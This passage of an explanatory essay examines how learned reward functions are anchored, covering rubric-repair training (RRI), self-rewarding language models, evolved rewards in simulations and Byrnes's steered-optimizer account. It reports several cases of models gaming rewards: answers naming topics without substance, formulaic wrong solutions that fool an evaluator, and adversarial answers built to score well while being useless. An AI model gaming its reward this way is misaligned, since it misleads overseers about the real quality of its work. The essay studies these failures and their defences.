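*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the reward model and the policy together. In its language experiment, a model learns to write tweets with positive sentiment. The upper level keeps adjusting the reward model to match pairwise human preferences, while the lower level trains the policy on the current version. The paper reports a substantial advantage over standard RLHF, which it attributes to standard RLHF ignoring how the reward model and policy affect each other. The reward model changes throughout training, but its updates always push it towards agreement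 with the human preferences.

### Rubrics that the system attacks and repairs

A common way to reward open-ended work is with a rubric, a list of things an answer should contain and errors it should avoid, each worth a number of points. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total of the rubric's positive points. If a rubric has criteria worth 8, 6 and −7 points, an answer that meets the first, misses the second and makes the error worth −7 scores (8 − 7)/14, or about 0.07.

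If a model writes both the tasks and the rubrics, the model in training soon learns to name the expected topics without saying anything of substance about them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, classed nearly 99% of the task-and-rubric pairs that their models first wrote as open to such exploitation. Their system, Recursive Reward Improvement or RRI, looks for these weaknesses before training does:

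1. A proposer writes a clinical task and a rubric for it, drawing on passages from medical references. It has a general description of the target benchmark but no example tasks.
2. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. The judge scores both answers. If the honest one leads by at least 0.20, the task goes into training.
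4. Otherwise a repair step rewrites the task and the rubric, and the adversary attacks again. The system adopts the rewrite if the adversary's lead has shrunk. After at most two rounds the task goes into training, even if the adversary still wins.
5. The solver, which is the model in training, writes eight answers to each task and learns to favour those that score above the average of the eight.

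Rubric repair continues during training. A separate comparison ranks the solver's answers without using the rubric. When the answer with the top rubric score is not among the best in that ranking, the repair step proposes new criteria. A new penalty is kept only if the judge finds the mistake it describes in the overrated answer and not in the better one. A new positive criterion is kept only if the better answer meets it and the overrated one does not.

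One task was to write a teaching summary on collarbone injuries in adolescents. The overrated answer scored 1.00 and the better one 0.47, partly because answers earned credit for mentioning that a missed displacement matters. The repair step added a 6-point criterion for reporting that roughly 30% of such dislocations compress structures in the chest. The rubric had 19 positive points, so the new criterion cut the 0.53 lead by 6/19, or 0.32.

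The last component, the meta-optimizer, carries these lessons over to future tasks. It is a language model that reads the solver's results, the exploits and the repairs, and rewrites the guidance that the proposer follows. A related component maintains a short memo of known exploits. Its successive versions compete on a fixed number, which should be as low as possible:

g = (adversary's average lead) + 2 × max(0, rise in the honest answers' average score − 0.02)

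Without the second term, a memo could reduce the adversary's lead by making rubrics so easy that honest answers scored well too. The rise counts from the first version measured, so many small steps towards leniency cannot add up unnoticed. Therefore, even the part of RRI that revises the instructions for writing rewards has a criterion it cannot revise.

Some of these constants were added because the loop went wrong without them. Dai and colleagues warn the meta-optimizer in its instructions that it could raise the solver's training scores at will by writing easier tasks, and that "every past failure of this loop did exactly that". They also specify the exact number of positive criteria for each rubric, because a stated range had drifted upward during training.

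### How much of the loop is self-contained?

Dai and colleagues compared RRI with a baseline in which the proposer's instructions never change and no adversary tests the rubrics. Both train the solver the same way. The comparison used HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks for which physicians wrote the requests and the rubrics.

| Solver | Training and validation judge | Before training | Baseline | RRI |
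|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | GPT-5.5-Chat | 0.329 | 0.424 | 0.533 |
| 27 billion parameters | GPT-5.5-Chat | 0.374 | 0.392 | 0.516 |
| 9 billion, frozen copy in every other role | Frozen copy | 0.348 | 0.418 | 0.521 |
| 9 billion, no retrieval of references | Frozen copy | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.421 |

The adversary contributes less to the gain than its role in the design suggests. With the 9-billion-parameter model, a version that evolves the instructions without an adversary scored 0.506, so the attacks and repairs added 0.027. This model's gain also came almost entirely from the 142 writing tasks, such as discharge summaries, where its score rose from 0.199 to 0.590. On consultation and research questions, it rose by only 0.005. The larger model improved more evenly across task types.

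The loop in the third row of the table uses no stronger model, and Dai and colleagues call it fully self-contained. Its judge, though, is a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model from before training, so the solver's original version always grades it. The proposer, adversary, repair step and meta-optimizer run on the same frozen weights. The judge's instructions are constants in the code. The scoring formula, including its deduction for long answers, comes from the benchmark, and the meta-optimizer steers the generated tasks towards the benchmark's statistics, such as its mix of task types. The medical references also come from outside the loop.

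The evidence that the loop works depends on another fixed standard, the physicians' rubrics. Every five updates the judge applies them to the solver's answers, and no part of the loop can rewrite them. The resulting validation score is not an outer objective in the way the count of meals was, because it does not select rewards. Dai and colleagues did not use it to choose a checkpoint either, since they always report the last one. But without it, readers could not tell whether a rising training score meant that the solver had improved at medicine or only at satisfying rubrics.

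In the self-contained run, the frozen copy was also the validation judge, so a bias in its marking could have affected both training and testing. Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.4, the benchmark's official judge, mark the same answers again. The baseline scored 0.352 and RRI 0.475. Both scores are lower than the frozen copy's, but the gap between them is slightly wider, which makes it unlikely that the solver had only learned to exploit its own judge's bias.

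A frozen judge still limits what the loop can correct. Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases in which the rubric and the blind comparison disagreed, and had GPT-5.5 check them. In 17% of the cases, it found that the answer the comparison preferred was not better. In one legal example, both answers relied on the same invented statute. In the runs aimed at a finance and law benchmark, the share of these mistakes grew from 19% in the first half of training to 30% in the second. As the easier faults disappear, more of the remaining ones are faults the system cannot check.

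### Other ways to anchor a changing rubric

Many other systems revise rubrics during training, and they differ in what they hold constant. *EvoRS* (2026) observes that most of them adapt the criteria but keep the same procedures for turning criteria into a reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that several also rely on preference labels, expert annotations or outside validators, and that their designers decide in advance how updates alternate between policy and rubric. Its own method revises the rubric only when it no longer distinguishes between answers, so the timing depends on events in training, but the designers still chose the test that triggers a revision.

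*EvoLM* (2026) uses no outside labels and instead builds its comparisons by pairing current answers with earlier ones. It trains its rubric writer on a measure called discriminative utility, which favours criteria that a small judge can apply reliably. This measure stays fixed while the rubrics and answers change. However, a rubric can separate two answers well without scoring the better one higher. Dai and colleagues raise this objection to methods that select criteria by how much they spread the scores.

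*EvoRubrics* (2026) provides some evidence of how much an outside anchor helps. The full system uses reference rubrics to train its rubric writer. A variant without them still improved a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, a related medical benchmark, but by less. Its rubric writer was also less balanced overall than the full system's, doing particularly well at judging safety, a theme that the medical training data emphasized.

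### Training on the model's own confidence

Self-rewarding training goes further, since the judge changes along with the model. In the original method, from 2024, a language model writes several answers, grades them, trains on the grades, and then grades the next round with its new weights. *EvoLM* notes that the grading prompt never changes. The same answer can still get a different grade in a later round, because the model grading it has changed.

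Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the model does not write a judgement at all. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it:

rₜ(x, y) = log πₜ(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and πₜ is the model at round t. An answer with probability 0.5 has a reward of −0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has a reward of −2.30. Each round trains a new model to raise the average reward, with a penalty for departing from the current model. The new model then defines the next round's reward.

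For example, suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty has a weight of 1, and training finds the exact optimum. The new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones, so the first answer rises to 0.66. It reaches 0.87 after a second round and 0.98 after a third. The answer that was most probable at the start ends up with nearly all the probability, whether or not it is correct.

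What Fu and colleagues prove is in keeping with this. They measure how unsure a model is by a condition number, κ, which is the average over prompts of 1/(probability of the model's favourite answer). A model that always gives its favourite a probability of 0.5 has a κ of 2, and one that gives it 0.01 has a κ of 100. Their first result concerns a single round with n training examples. In the worst case, whatever algorithm is used, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its favourite answer no more than half the probability is at least of the order of

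√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ belongs to the starting model and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. A very unsure model may therefore need a great many examples before one round helps it.

For T rounds, they bound the share of prompts on which the favourite's probability is still no higher than 1 − δ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

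The number c is the lowest probability that a favourite answer has on any prompt in any round, and γ measures how far favourites stay ahead of their closest alternatives. The second term in the square brackets represents the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with T. If nc is 100, each extra round divides the term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, and propose this as the explanation for why self-rewarding works.

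The bound supports a weaker conclusion. Because c is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting one, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, so even unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound. A weak starting model also makes c small, which permanently raises the first term. Although the proof shows that κ stabilizes over the rounds, the final guarantee still depends on the starting model.

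More importantly, the theorem is about confidence, not correctness. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. The rule that turns probabilities into rewards, the form and strength of the penalty, and the source of the prompts all stay fixed. The starting model is also given, and in the example above it determines which answer wins. No score from outside the model is used at any point. Whether such a fixed rule amounts to a fixed objective is a further question.

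### What happens without an outside score

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows how such a loop can go wrong. Its reward comes from an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution, not from raw probabilities. When a model trained on its own evaluations, its reasoning accuracy rose strongly at first, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes" when the solutions were wrong. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also avoided it, but knowing when to stop requires an outside measure of accuracy.

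Similar problems occur in writing tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification signal began inserting stray non-English tokens into stories.

Models can exploit a fixed reward too. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on the scores of a preference reward model. The scores kept rising, but performance on external benchmarks eventually declined. The researchers then had a language model inspect the answers during training and write penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Adding these changing penalties allowed longer training and gave better benchmark results than the fixed reward alone. The researchers could see both the decline and the improvement because they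 measured performance separately from the reward.

Holding a criterion constant thus prevents it from drifting with the model, but does not make it a good one. The systems differ widely in how much they hold constant and in whether any of it comes from outside the model:

| System | What is learned | What updates it | What stays fixed while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | Reward code | A language model revises the best candidate of each batch | The task score that ranks candidates, except where a person gives the feedback |
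| ARBO (Li and colleagues) | Reward code and the agent's notes | An agent that reads the full record of earlier candidates | The task score, the learning algorithm, the agent's weights and the rule for when to explore |
| *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* | Reward functions and the model that proposes them | Reinforcement learning on the proposer | Performance on the validation tasks as the proposer's reward |
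| Meta-learned shaping (Chu) | A correction to the reward model | Gradient steps on the outer loss | The recorded preferences, the form of the loss and the base reward model |
| *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* | The reward model, alongside the policy | Gradient steps at both levels | Agreement with pairwise human preferences as the upper-level objective |
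| RRI (Dai and colleagues) | Tasks, rubrics and the guidance for writing them, alongside the solver | Attacks, repairs and the meta-optimizer | The judge and its instructions, the scoring formula, the tests for accepting repairs and the benchmark's statistics |
| *EvoLM* | The rubric writer, alongside the policy | Alternating updates on current and earlier answers | Discriminative utility as the rubric writer's objective |
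| Self-rewarding by log-probability (Fu and colleagues) | The model, and with it the reward | Each round of training on the model's own probabilities | The scoring rule, the penalty, the source of prompts and the starting model, but no outside score |

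## Must the chain of objectives end in a fixed one?

Every system described so far keeps something constant while it runs, even if it is only a scoring rule and a starting model. This could be an accident of engineering, since researchers like to have a number they can plot. But there is also an argument that no system could do without it:

1. Learning a reward function means favouring some reward functions over others.
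2. Favouring one over another requires a criterion.
3. A criterion is either fixed or learned, and a learned criterion requires another criterion.
4. A finite system cannot contain an endless series of criteria, so it must have some update rule that nothing inside it chose.

With some repairs, the premises show that every system that learns its own reward function has a fixed rule, but not that it has a fixed final objective which all its learned rewards serve.

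### Testing the premises

If learning involves favouring some rewards over others, a reward can change without being learned. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population in which each newborn inherits its parent's reward weights with random mutations. To see what mutation does by itself, they also let two weights wander at random for 100 or 1,000 steps. The weights stayed near zero at first and then spread towards the extremes. A system could escape the argument by letting its reward drift in this way, but it would not be learning that reward.

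The word "criterion" in premise 2 is ambiguous. It may mean a score for each candidate, like the forager's count of meals, but learning doesn't need one. An outer loop could run contests between pairs of reward functions and keep the winners, and A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. No set of scores fits these results, because A would have to score higher than itself. If "criterion" means only that something makes one outcome more likely than another, the premise is true but uninformative.

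Premise 3 is false as stated, because two learned things can shape each other. In self-rewarding training, the model's grades are used to update the model, and the updated model gives the next grades. There is no further criterion above the grades, but there is still a procedure for turning them into new weights, so such a loop is not a counterexample to premise 4.

That last premise holds for almost any system one can describe. A system's state can be defined as everything about it that can change, including its policy, its reward and any standards it uses to judge the reward. Some update rule must then determine the next state, or at least how probable each possible next state is. If the program can rewrite its own learning algorithm, the algorithm is part of the state, and the update rule is whatever executes the program, such as the processor. The system could not have chosen its first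 update rule, because it would already have needed one to make that choice.

Whether the rule is fixed depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An engineer who stops a training run and edits the optimizer changes the program's rule, but in a larger system that includes the engineer, the edit is a change of state. The rule also becomes less informative as the system can revise more of itself. A processor will run the forager's search just as well if the program counts empty boxes instead of meals, so we cannot infer what the search favours from the fact that the processor is fixed.

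### A fixed rule without a fixed objective

For a rule to have an objective in the relevant sense, there must be some quantity that depends on the system's current state and tends to rise as the rule operates. When Zheng and colleagues' gradient method works as intended, extrinsic return is such a quantity. Not every rule has one, as a system with just two changing numbers can show:

x changes at the rate y

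y changes at the rate −x

One might read x as an agent's level of some activity, relative to normal, and y as the reward for it. The agent increases the activity while the reward is positive. The reward falls while the activity is above normal, much as a novelty bonus wears off.

Suppose x starts at 1 and y at 0. Because x is positive, y falls, and once y is negative, x falls too. The pair passes through (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), returns to (1, 0) after about 6.3 units of time, and then repeats the cycle. Every other starting point also gives a circle centred on (0, 0), except (0, 0) itself, where x and y stay constant.

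If some quantity V(x, y) rose along this path, it would be higher after one round than at the start. But x and y have returned to their old values, so V must have too. No function of x and y can rise all the way round. The most it can do is stay constant, as x² + y² does:

rate of change of x² + y² = 2x · y + 2y · (−x) = 0

Changing one sign gives the system an objective. If y changes at the rate x instead of −x, the product xy rises at the rate x² + y², which is positive everywhere except (0, 0). Both rules are fixed and equally simple, but only the second has a quantity that it keeps increasing.

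Each part of the circling rule has its own objective. At each moment, x moves in the direction that raises xy, and y moves in the direction that lowers it. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because one side's gain is the other's loss. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, use a game of this form to show why training can go in circles when several parts of a system each follow their own gradient. They see no reason to expect the combined motion to be the gradient of any single function. Their examples of machine learning with interacting objectives include curiosity-driven agents and multi-level optimization, the family that nested reward learning belongs to. They point out that without a single objective, there is no way to measure progress.

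Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two pure kinds of game, though most games mix them. In a potential game, the players' separate improvements together follow the gradient of one shared function. In what they call a Hamiltonian game, the motion conserves a quantity, as motion around the circle conserves x² + y². *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) describes the difference geometrically, with motion along a gradient in the first kind and at right angles to one in the second.

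In a mixed game, some quantity may still move steadily in one direction. If x and y also each shrink at a rate of one tenth of their current value, the path spirals inwards and x² + y² falls the whole time, although the motion does not follow the gradient of any function. The circle is therefore a special case. It proves that a fixed rule need not have a fixed objective, but it does not show that reward-learning systems usually lack one. Eureka, for example, has a fixed objective when it ranks its candidate rewards by a task score, because the engineers wrote that score into the program.

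### Selection that nobody scores

In nature, no experimenter selects the animals that eat the most. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) consider open-ended environments, where genes or other replicators compete endlessly for a limited resource. They write that fitness in such an environment "is not defined anywhere but simply emerges" from survival and reproduction.

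Abrantes and colleagues also adapt Singh and colleagues' optimal-reward formula to a population of agents. The formula applies to one agent as before if all the others keep their behaviour fixed. If the others are learning too, the agent's environment keeps changing, which changes the fitness of a given way of behaving and therefore the optimal reward. They conclude that evolving rewards have no clear fixed point on which to settle.

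Their own experiments do not test this, because their agents do not inherit rewards. The researchers designed the reward themselves. At each step, every agent receives the sum of its genetic similarity to all living agents, including itself. A relative that shares 16 of its 32 genes adds 0.5. In the simpler of their two worlds, where offspring are exact genetic copies, the agents first learned to attack everyone they met. They then became better at gathering food and began to reproduce, later learned to spare their kin, and finally, when old and infertile, let younger relatives eat them. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, so even a drastic change in behaviour is not in itself evidence that the objective has changed.

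Kanagawa and Doya's agents do inherit their rewards. Each one has a store of energy, which rises by 1 when it eats and falls a little at every step, faster if it moves vigorously. Agents with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to reproduce, and the risk of death also grows with age. A child gets 40% of its parent's energy and a mutated copy of its reward weights, but none of its learned behaviour. The reward is

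r = w₁ · (food eaten) + 0.01 · w₂ · (force of movement)

Both weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, each for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. By the end, the weight on food was positive in nearly all agents and usually above 4. The weight on movement was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if penalizing movement helps agents save energy, but strongly positive in the other two. The researchers suggest that a reward for moving gets newborns to explore before they have found any food.

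The results changed with the food supply. In a smaller world, where food was so dense that agents ate more than four times as much per step, the weight on food rose only slightly and evolution almost stopped. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya also added other foods. The weight on a poor food, worth 0.2 units of energy, varied from negative to positive. The weight on a poisonous food, which reduced an agent's energy, was positive in most runs, although the weight on normal food was higher.

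The programmers wrote fixed rules for energy, birth and death, but no part of this program computes fitness or ranks reward functions. A reader who knew only those rules could have predicted that agents would come to find ordinary food rewarding, but would probably have been wrong about how rewarding they would find poison. The outer objective here is an observer's inference, and it explains some parts of the evolved reward much better than others.

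The rules alone may not even determine which of two rewards is better. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let prey and predators evolve their rewards together, and the rewards now also depended on seeing prey and seeing predators. For prey, a negative weight on predators works like fear, and a positive weight on other prey draws them into groups. In two of the five main runs, most prey evolved a strong attraction to one another along with a positive weight on predators, which looks like a mistake on its own.

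In another run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One relied mainly on staying in groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more strongly. The solitary lineage was smaller at first but overtook the other between 8 and 9 million steps. Similar splits occurred in other runs, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a strategy can do well by differing from the majority's. If so, the two reward functions have no fixed ranking, because the success of each depends on how common the other is. The numbers of prey and predators also rose and fell in cycles of about a million steps, but an instance of the circle would require the rewards themselves to keep returning to earlier values.

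### Is an outer objective only a redescription?

Someone might answer that the circling numbers do have an objective, which is to go round in circles. More generally, one can describe any behaviour as maximizing something, so saying that a system has an outer objective seems empty.

Coherence arguments hold that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a strategy that some alternative would sometimes beat and never do worse than. Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this rules out no behaviour, since one can view whatever an agent does as maximizing some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains how to construct one, by choosing a utility function that ranks the history that actually occurred above all others. The same method works for an outer loop if one gives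 a score of 1 to whichever reward function it ended up with and 0 to the rest.

This is consistent with the proof about the circle, which covered only quantities that depend on the current values of x and y. A function of the whole history can count completed rounds, and that count rises. But the function adds nothing to the rule someone derived it from. If the path had been a square, someone could just as easily have written a function that favoured squares.

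Biologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether Darwin's explanation by "survival of the fittest" succeeds depends on what "fitness" means. If an organism's fitness is just the number of offspring it actually has, then "the fitter organisms had more offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. According to *fitness and explanation* (1988), the received view in philosophy of biology accepts this and treats fitness as a propensity, or tendency, to reproduce successfully. *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* argues that this answers the charge of circularity.

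Two newborns in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation may inherit identical reward weights, and so have the same propensity to reproduce, yet leave different numbers of children because one was born beside some food. A claim about propensities can also turn out to be wrong. If a positive weight on food helps agents reproduce, it should spread again when the simulation is restarted with different random numbers, and it did in run after run.

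An outer objective is similarly more than a redescription if the program computes it and acts on the result. The forager's search contains a count of meals, and if someone replaced it with a count of opened boxes, the search could pick a different winner. The count is in the code, so nobody has to infer it from the search's behaviour. An objective that nothing computes is also more than a redescription if we can use it to predict which rewards will survive in cases that were not used to infer it. A utility function that favours whatever happened fails this test because it can't be specified until the outcome is known.

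MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a proposed objective predicts a system's behaviour. They imagine one agent for each possible level of competence at pursuing the objective, each otherwise as random as possible, and find the one that best predicts what the system does. The measure is how much better that agent's predictions are than uniform guessing, in average log-probability.

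In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best imagined agent also chooses correctly 80% of the time, so the mouse's score for the objective of getting cheese is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any objective it cannot affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from reliably preventing it.

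The measure does not answer the emptiness objection by itself, because anyone who chooses the objective after watching the behaviour can find one that fits perfectly. For example, a mouse that always walks left scores 0 for getting cheese but the maximum of 0.69 for being on the left. The objective therefore has to be chosen beforehand, or from a limited set, and then tested on new behaviour. One could test an outer loop in the same way, by treating its choice of which rewards to keep as the behaviour to predict.

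*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It examines attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour and internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The criticism has little force when the program computes the outer objective, because the code defines the score. It matters more for simulated evolution, where an observer has to decide what counts as success and over how many generations. The observer can narrow that choice by testing how well each description predicts what happens, but more than one may predict equally well.

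### Three senses in which a goal can be a system's own

People discussing the regress often conclude that a system's goals are not really its own because something outside the system determined its reward. But "its own" can refer to where a goal came from, what it is about, or who can revise it.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, helps to separate a goal's origin from its content. He distinguishes a motivation's function from the mechanism that produces it. The function is ultimately to contribute to an animal's biological fitness or to be useful to a robot's user. He classifies motivations by what they lead the agent to acquire. Extrinsic motivations, such as hunger, serve to obtain material resources or meet the user's goals. Intrinsic motivations, such as curiosity, serve to gain knowledge and skills that become useful only later. He finds the word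 "intrinsic" misleading because it suggests "internal", although both kinds involve mechanisms inside the agent.

A programmer can write a curiosity reward that measures how much a robot's predictions have improved. This reward is about the robot's knowledge, but it came entirely from the programmer. The forager's reward, which is about hunger and boxes, came from a search, and neither agent can alter its reward.

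| Case | Where the reward came from | What it is about | Who or what can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager with boxes | A search that counted meals | Hunger and the condition of the boxes | The researchers, by running another search |
| Robot with a hand-written curiosity reward | The programmer | The robot's own knowledge | The programmer |
| Simulated animals (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) | Inheritance, mutation, births and deaths | Food and movement | Nothing during a lifetime; mutation between generations |
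| Self-rewarding language model | The starting model and the training procedure | The quality of answers, as the model grades it | Each round of training; the developers, if they intervene |

The regress directly concerns only where a goal came from. If every system has an update rule it did not choose, then every learned reward comes partly from a source the system did not choose. The same is true of people. Someone may want to be a doctor because of her temperament and upbringing, which she did not choose, but we would still ordinarily call the ambition hers.

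A goal's content also can't be inferred from its origin alone. The worm forager's outer objective counted only worms, but its best reward function mainly rewarded novelty. Nobody could have inferred this just from knowing that the search followed a fixed rule.

Who can revise a goal is another separate question. Developers could freeze one of two identical copies of a self-rewarding model and let the other keep training on its own grades. The copies would have the same history and grade answers the same way up to that point, but only the second would change its standards afterward. The unchosen rule limits which revisions are possible, and the second model's revisions would start from the standards it already has. But we can't tell from the regress whether people can step in, or whether the system could stop them. An engineer who concludes that she can still change a system's goals because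 they came from her outer objective needs a separate argument for that conclusion.

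## What does evolution's selection of brains show about learned rewards?

Animals are the oldest example of learners whose rewards came from an outer process. Researchers cite the evolution of the human brain both as a warning about AI and as a reason for hope. They disagree partly because there are two separate gaps between reproductive success and what people want, and each side tends to have a different gap in mind.

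### From fitness to drives, and from drives to values

| Layer | In human evolution |
|---|---|
| Designer's intent | None |
| Outer objective | Reproductive success |
| Learned reward | Innate drives, such as hunger, pain, sexual pleasure and curiosity |
| Agent's goals | An adult's values, such as bringing up her children well or finishing a novel |

Human evolution had no designer, so it cannot show how an outer objective fails to capture a designer's intent. It is relevant only to the other three layers, and even there, nothing in nature computes reproductive success, which is an observer's summary of births and deaths.

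Contraception illustrates the gap between fitness and drives. While human drives were evolving, sex often led to children, and a drive towards sex was enough to produce them. But the pleasure of sex does not depend on whether conception is possible, so a couple who use contraception satisfy the drive without adding to their reproductive success.

Natural selection could hardly have closed this gap by rewarding reproduction directly. Such a reward would come far too late, according to an essay on the brain in the magazine Asterisk, since an animal that had to learn from it would already have died or failed to mate. *Learning and evolution* notes that selection depends on one number per life, the number of offspring, while an individual's senses supply information all the time. That sensory information indicates only very indirectly how well the individual is doing, but evolution may be able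 to turn some of it into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself. The forager's reward for opening boxes served the same purpose, so a difference between fitness and reward is not in itself a sign that selection went wrong.

A person's values can differ from the drives that helped form them. A drug that produced the exact feeling of having written a good novel would satisfy the brain's reward circuits as well as writing one would, and much sooner. Many people would still refuse it. Their drives helped form their ambition, but the ambition is to write the novel, not to receive the signal those drives produce.

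The two gaps can offset each other. Someone who refuses the drug gives up reward, but she is probably more likely to earn a living and look after her children than someone who takes it every day, so she stays closer to the outer objective. A trained system that does not pursue its reward has therefore not necessarily moved further from the criterion that selected the reward.

### How drives could train a brain

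Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed an account of how the brain develops values from drives. The Asterisk essay explains and largely endorses his account, in which the brain has two interacting parts. The learning subsystem is mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work, but it produces little of use at birth. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it changes much less during life. It controls innate reflexes and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

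The steering subsystem corresponds to an artificial system's learned reward, since natural selection supplied it and the animal then learns from it. Species with much the same learning machinery can still learn different things because their steering subsystems reward different things. A young squirrel attends to acorns, while a child attends to faces and voices.

The account has to explain how fixed circuits can reward things they have no means of recognizing. A researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires feels ashamed, but no innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist. Byrnes's answer is that the learning subsystem contains many circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples:

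1. Tickling gives a baby signs of mild danger in an otherwise safe situation, and an innate circuit responds with laughter.
2. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laughter. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections, and the others weaken.
3. As the child's model of the world develops, the assessor finds more abstract patterns that predict the same response, such as a joke or an awkward silence.
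4. These learned patterns can then set off the innate response, and with it the signals that shape further learning.

Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of such assessors. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, so it is much like a value function. Because the steering subsystem can use the assessors' output, part of what rewards an adult depends on concepts she learned. Drives and values are therefore less cleanly separated in a brain than in the table, and her genes alone could not have determined what she came to care about.

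As evidence, the essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits an elaborate steering subsystem, but these regions also control bodily functions, including the heartbeat, so one might expect a variety of cells there anyway. Songbirds provide more specific support. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and practises it thousands of times, and some of its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the memorized song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward signal therefore depends on a song the bird learned during its life. But this does not establish that Thought Assessors produce the signal, and the essay describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

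### Mesa-optimizers and steered optimizers

Byrnes uses this picture of the brain to distinguish two ways to get a machine that plans. In the first, an automatic search scores whole algorithms on what they do and modifies them until it finds one that plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such an algorithm a mesa-optimizer. If it has a goal, the search produced that goal along with the algorithm, and by default nobody knows what it is. In the second, people write the learning and planning algorithm themselves, and another process monitors it as it runs and corrects it, most simply by sending rewards. Byrnes calls the result a steered optimizer. Its programmers understand it at the start, but it becomes harder to understand as it learns.

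He thinks that highly capable AI is at least as likely to come from steering as from search, partly because search can take much longer. If a system needs a long life to learn about the world, a search that scores whole lives is very slow. In human evolution, each life took decades. A steered optimizer might need only one long run, or a few dozen to fix bugs. The programmer can't use the simpler method of writing the goal directly into the program, because a system that builds its own model of the world starts with no concept of, say, a paperclip, so its code contains nothing to attach the goal to.

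The human brain fits both descriptions, since evolution searched over whole brains and the steering subsystem corrects each brain as it learns. A system with a learned reward also combines search with steering, but in a different way:

| | Mesa-optimizer | Steered optimizer | Forager with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what produces the learning algorithm | The search | People | People |
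| Who or what produces the reward | The search, if the algorithm contains one | Usually people | The search |
| When correction arrives | After each trial, as a change to the algorithm | Throughout the run | Throughout each lifetime, as rewards; the reward function itself changes only between lifetimes |
| How many runs it takes | Millions, at Byrnes's guess | One, or a few dozen | Many lifetimes for each of 54,000 candidates |

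The forager thus resembles a very simple steered optimizer that does not plan, and its learned reward resembles a steering subsystem found by a search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes considers it unlikely that an automated search will discover a learning algorithm and a reward calculator "tangled together into a big black box". He expects people to design the learning algorithm by ordinary engineering. The forager's designers engineered its learning algorithm this way but used a search to find the reward, so they had to find out what the agent was learning from even though they knew exactly how it learned.

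They also lost much of the time that steering saves, because their search had to score complete lifetimes. Zheng and colleagues' gradient method avoids this by adjusting the reward while the agent learns. Self-rewarding language models fit the comparison least well, because the same network gives the rewards and learns from them.

### A warning, and a reply to it

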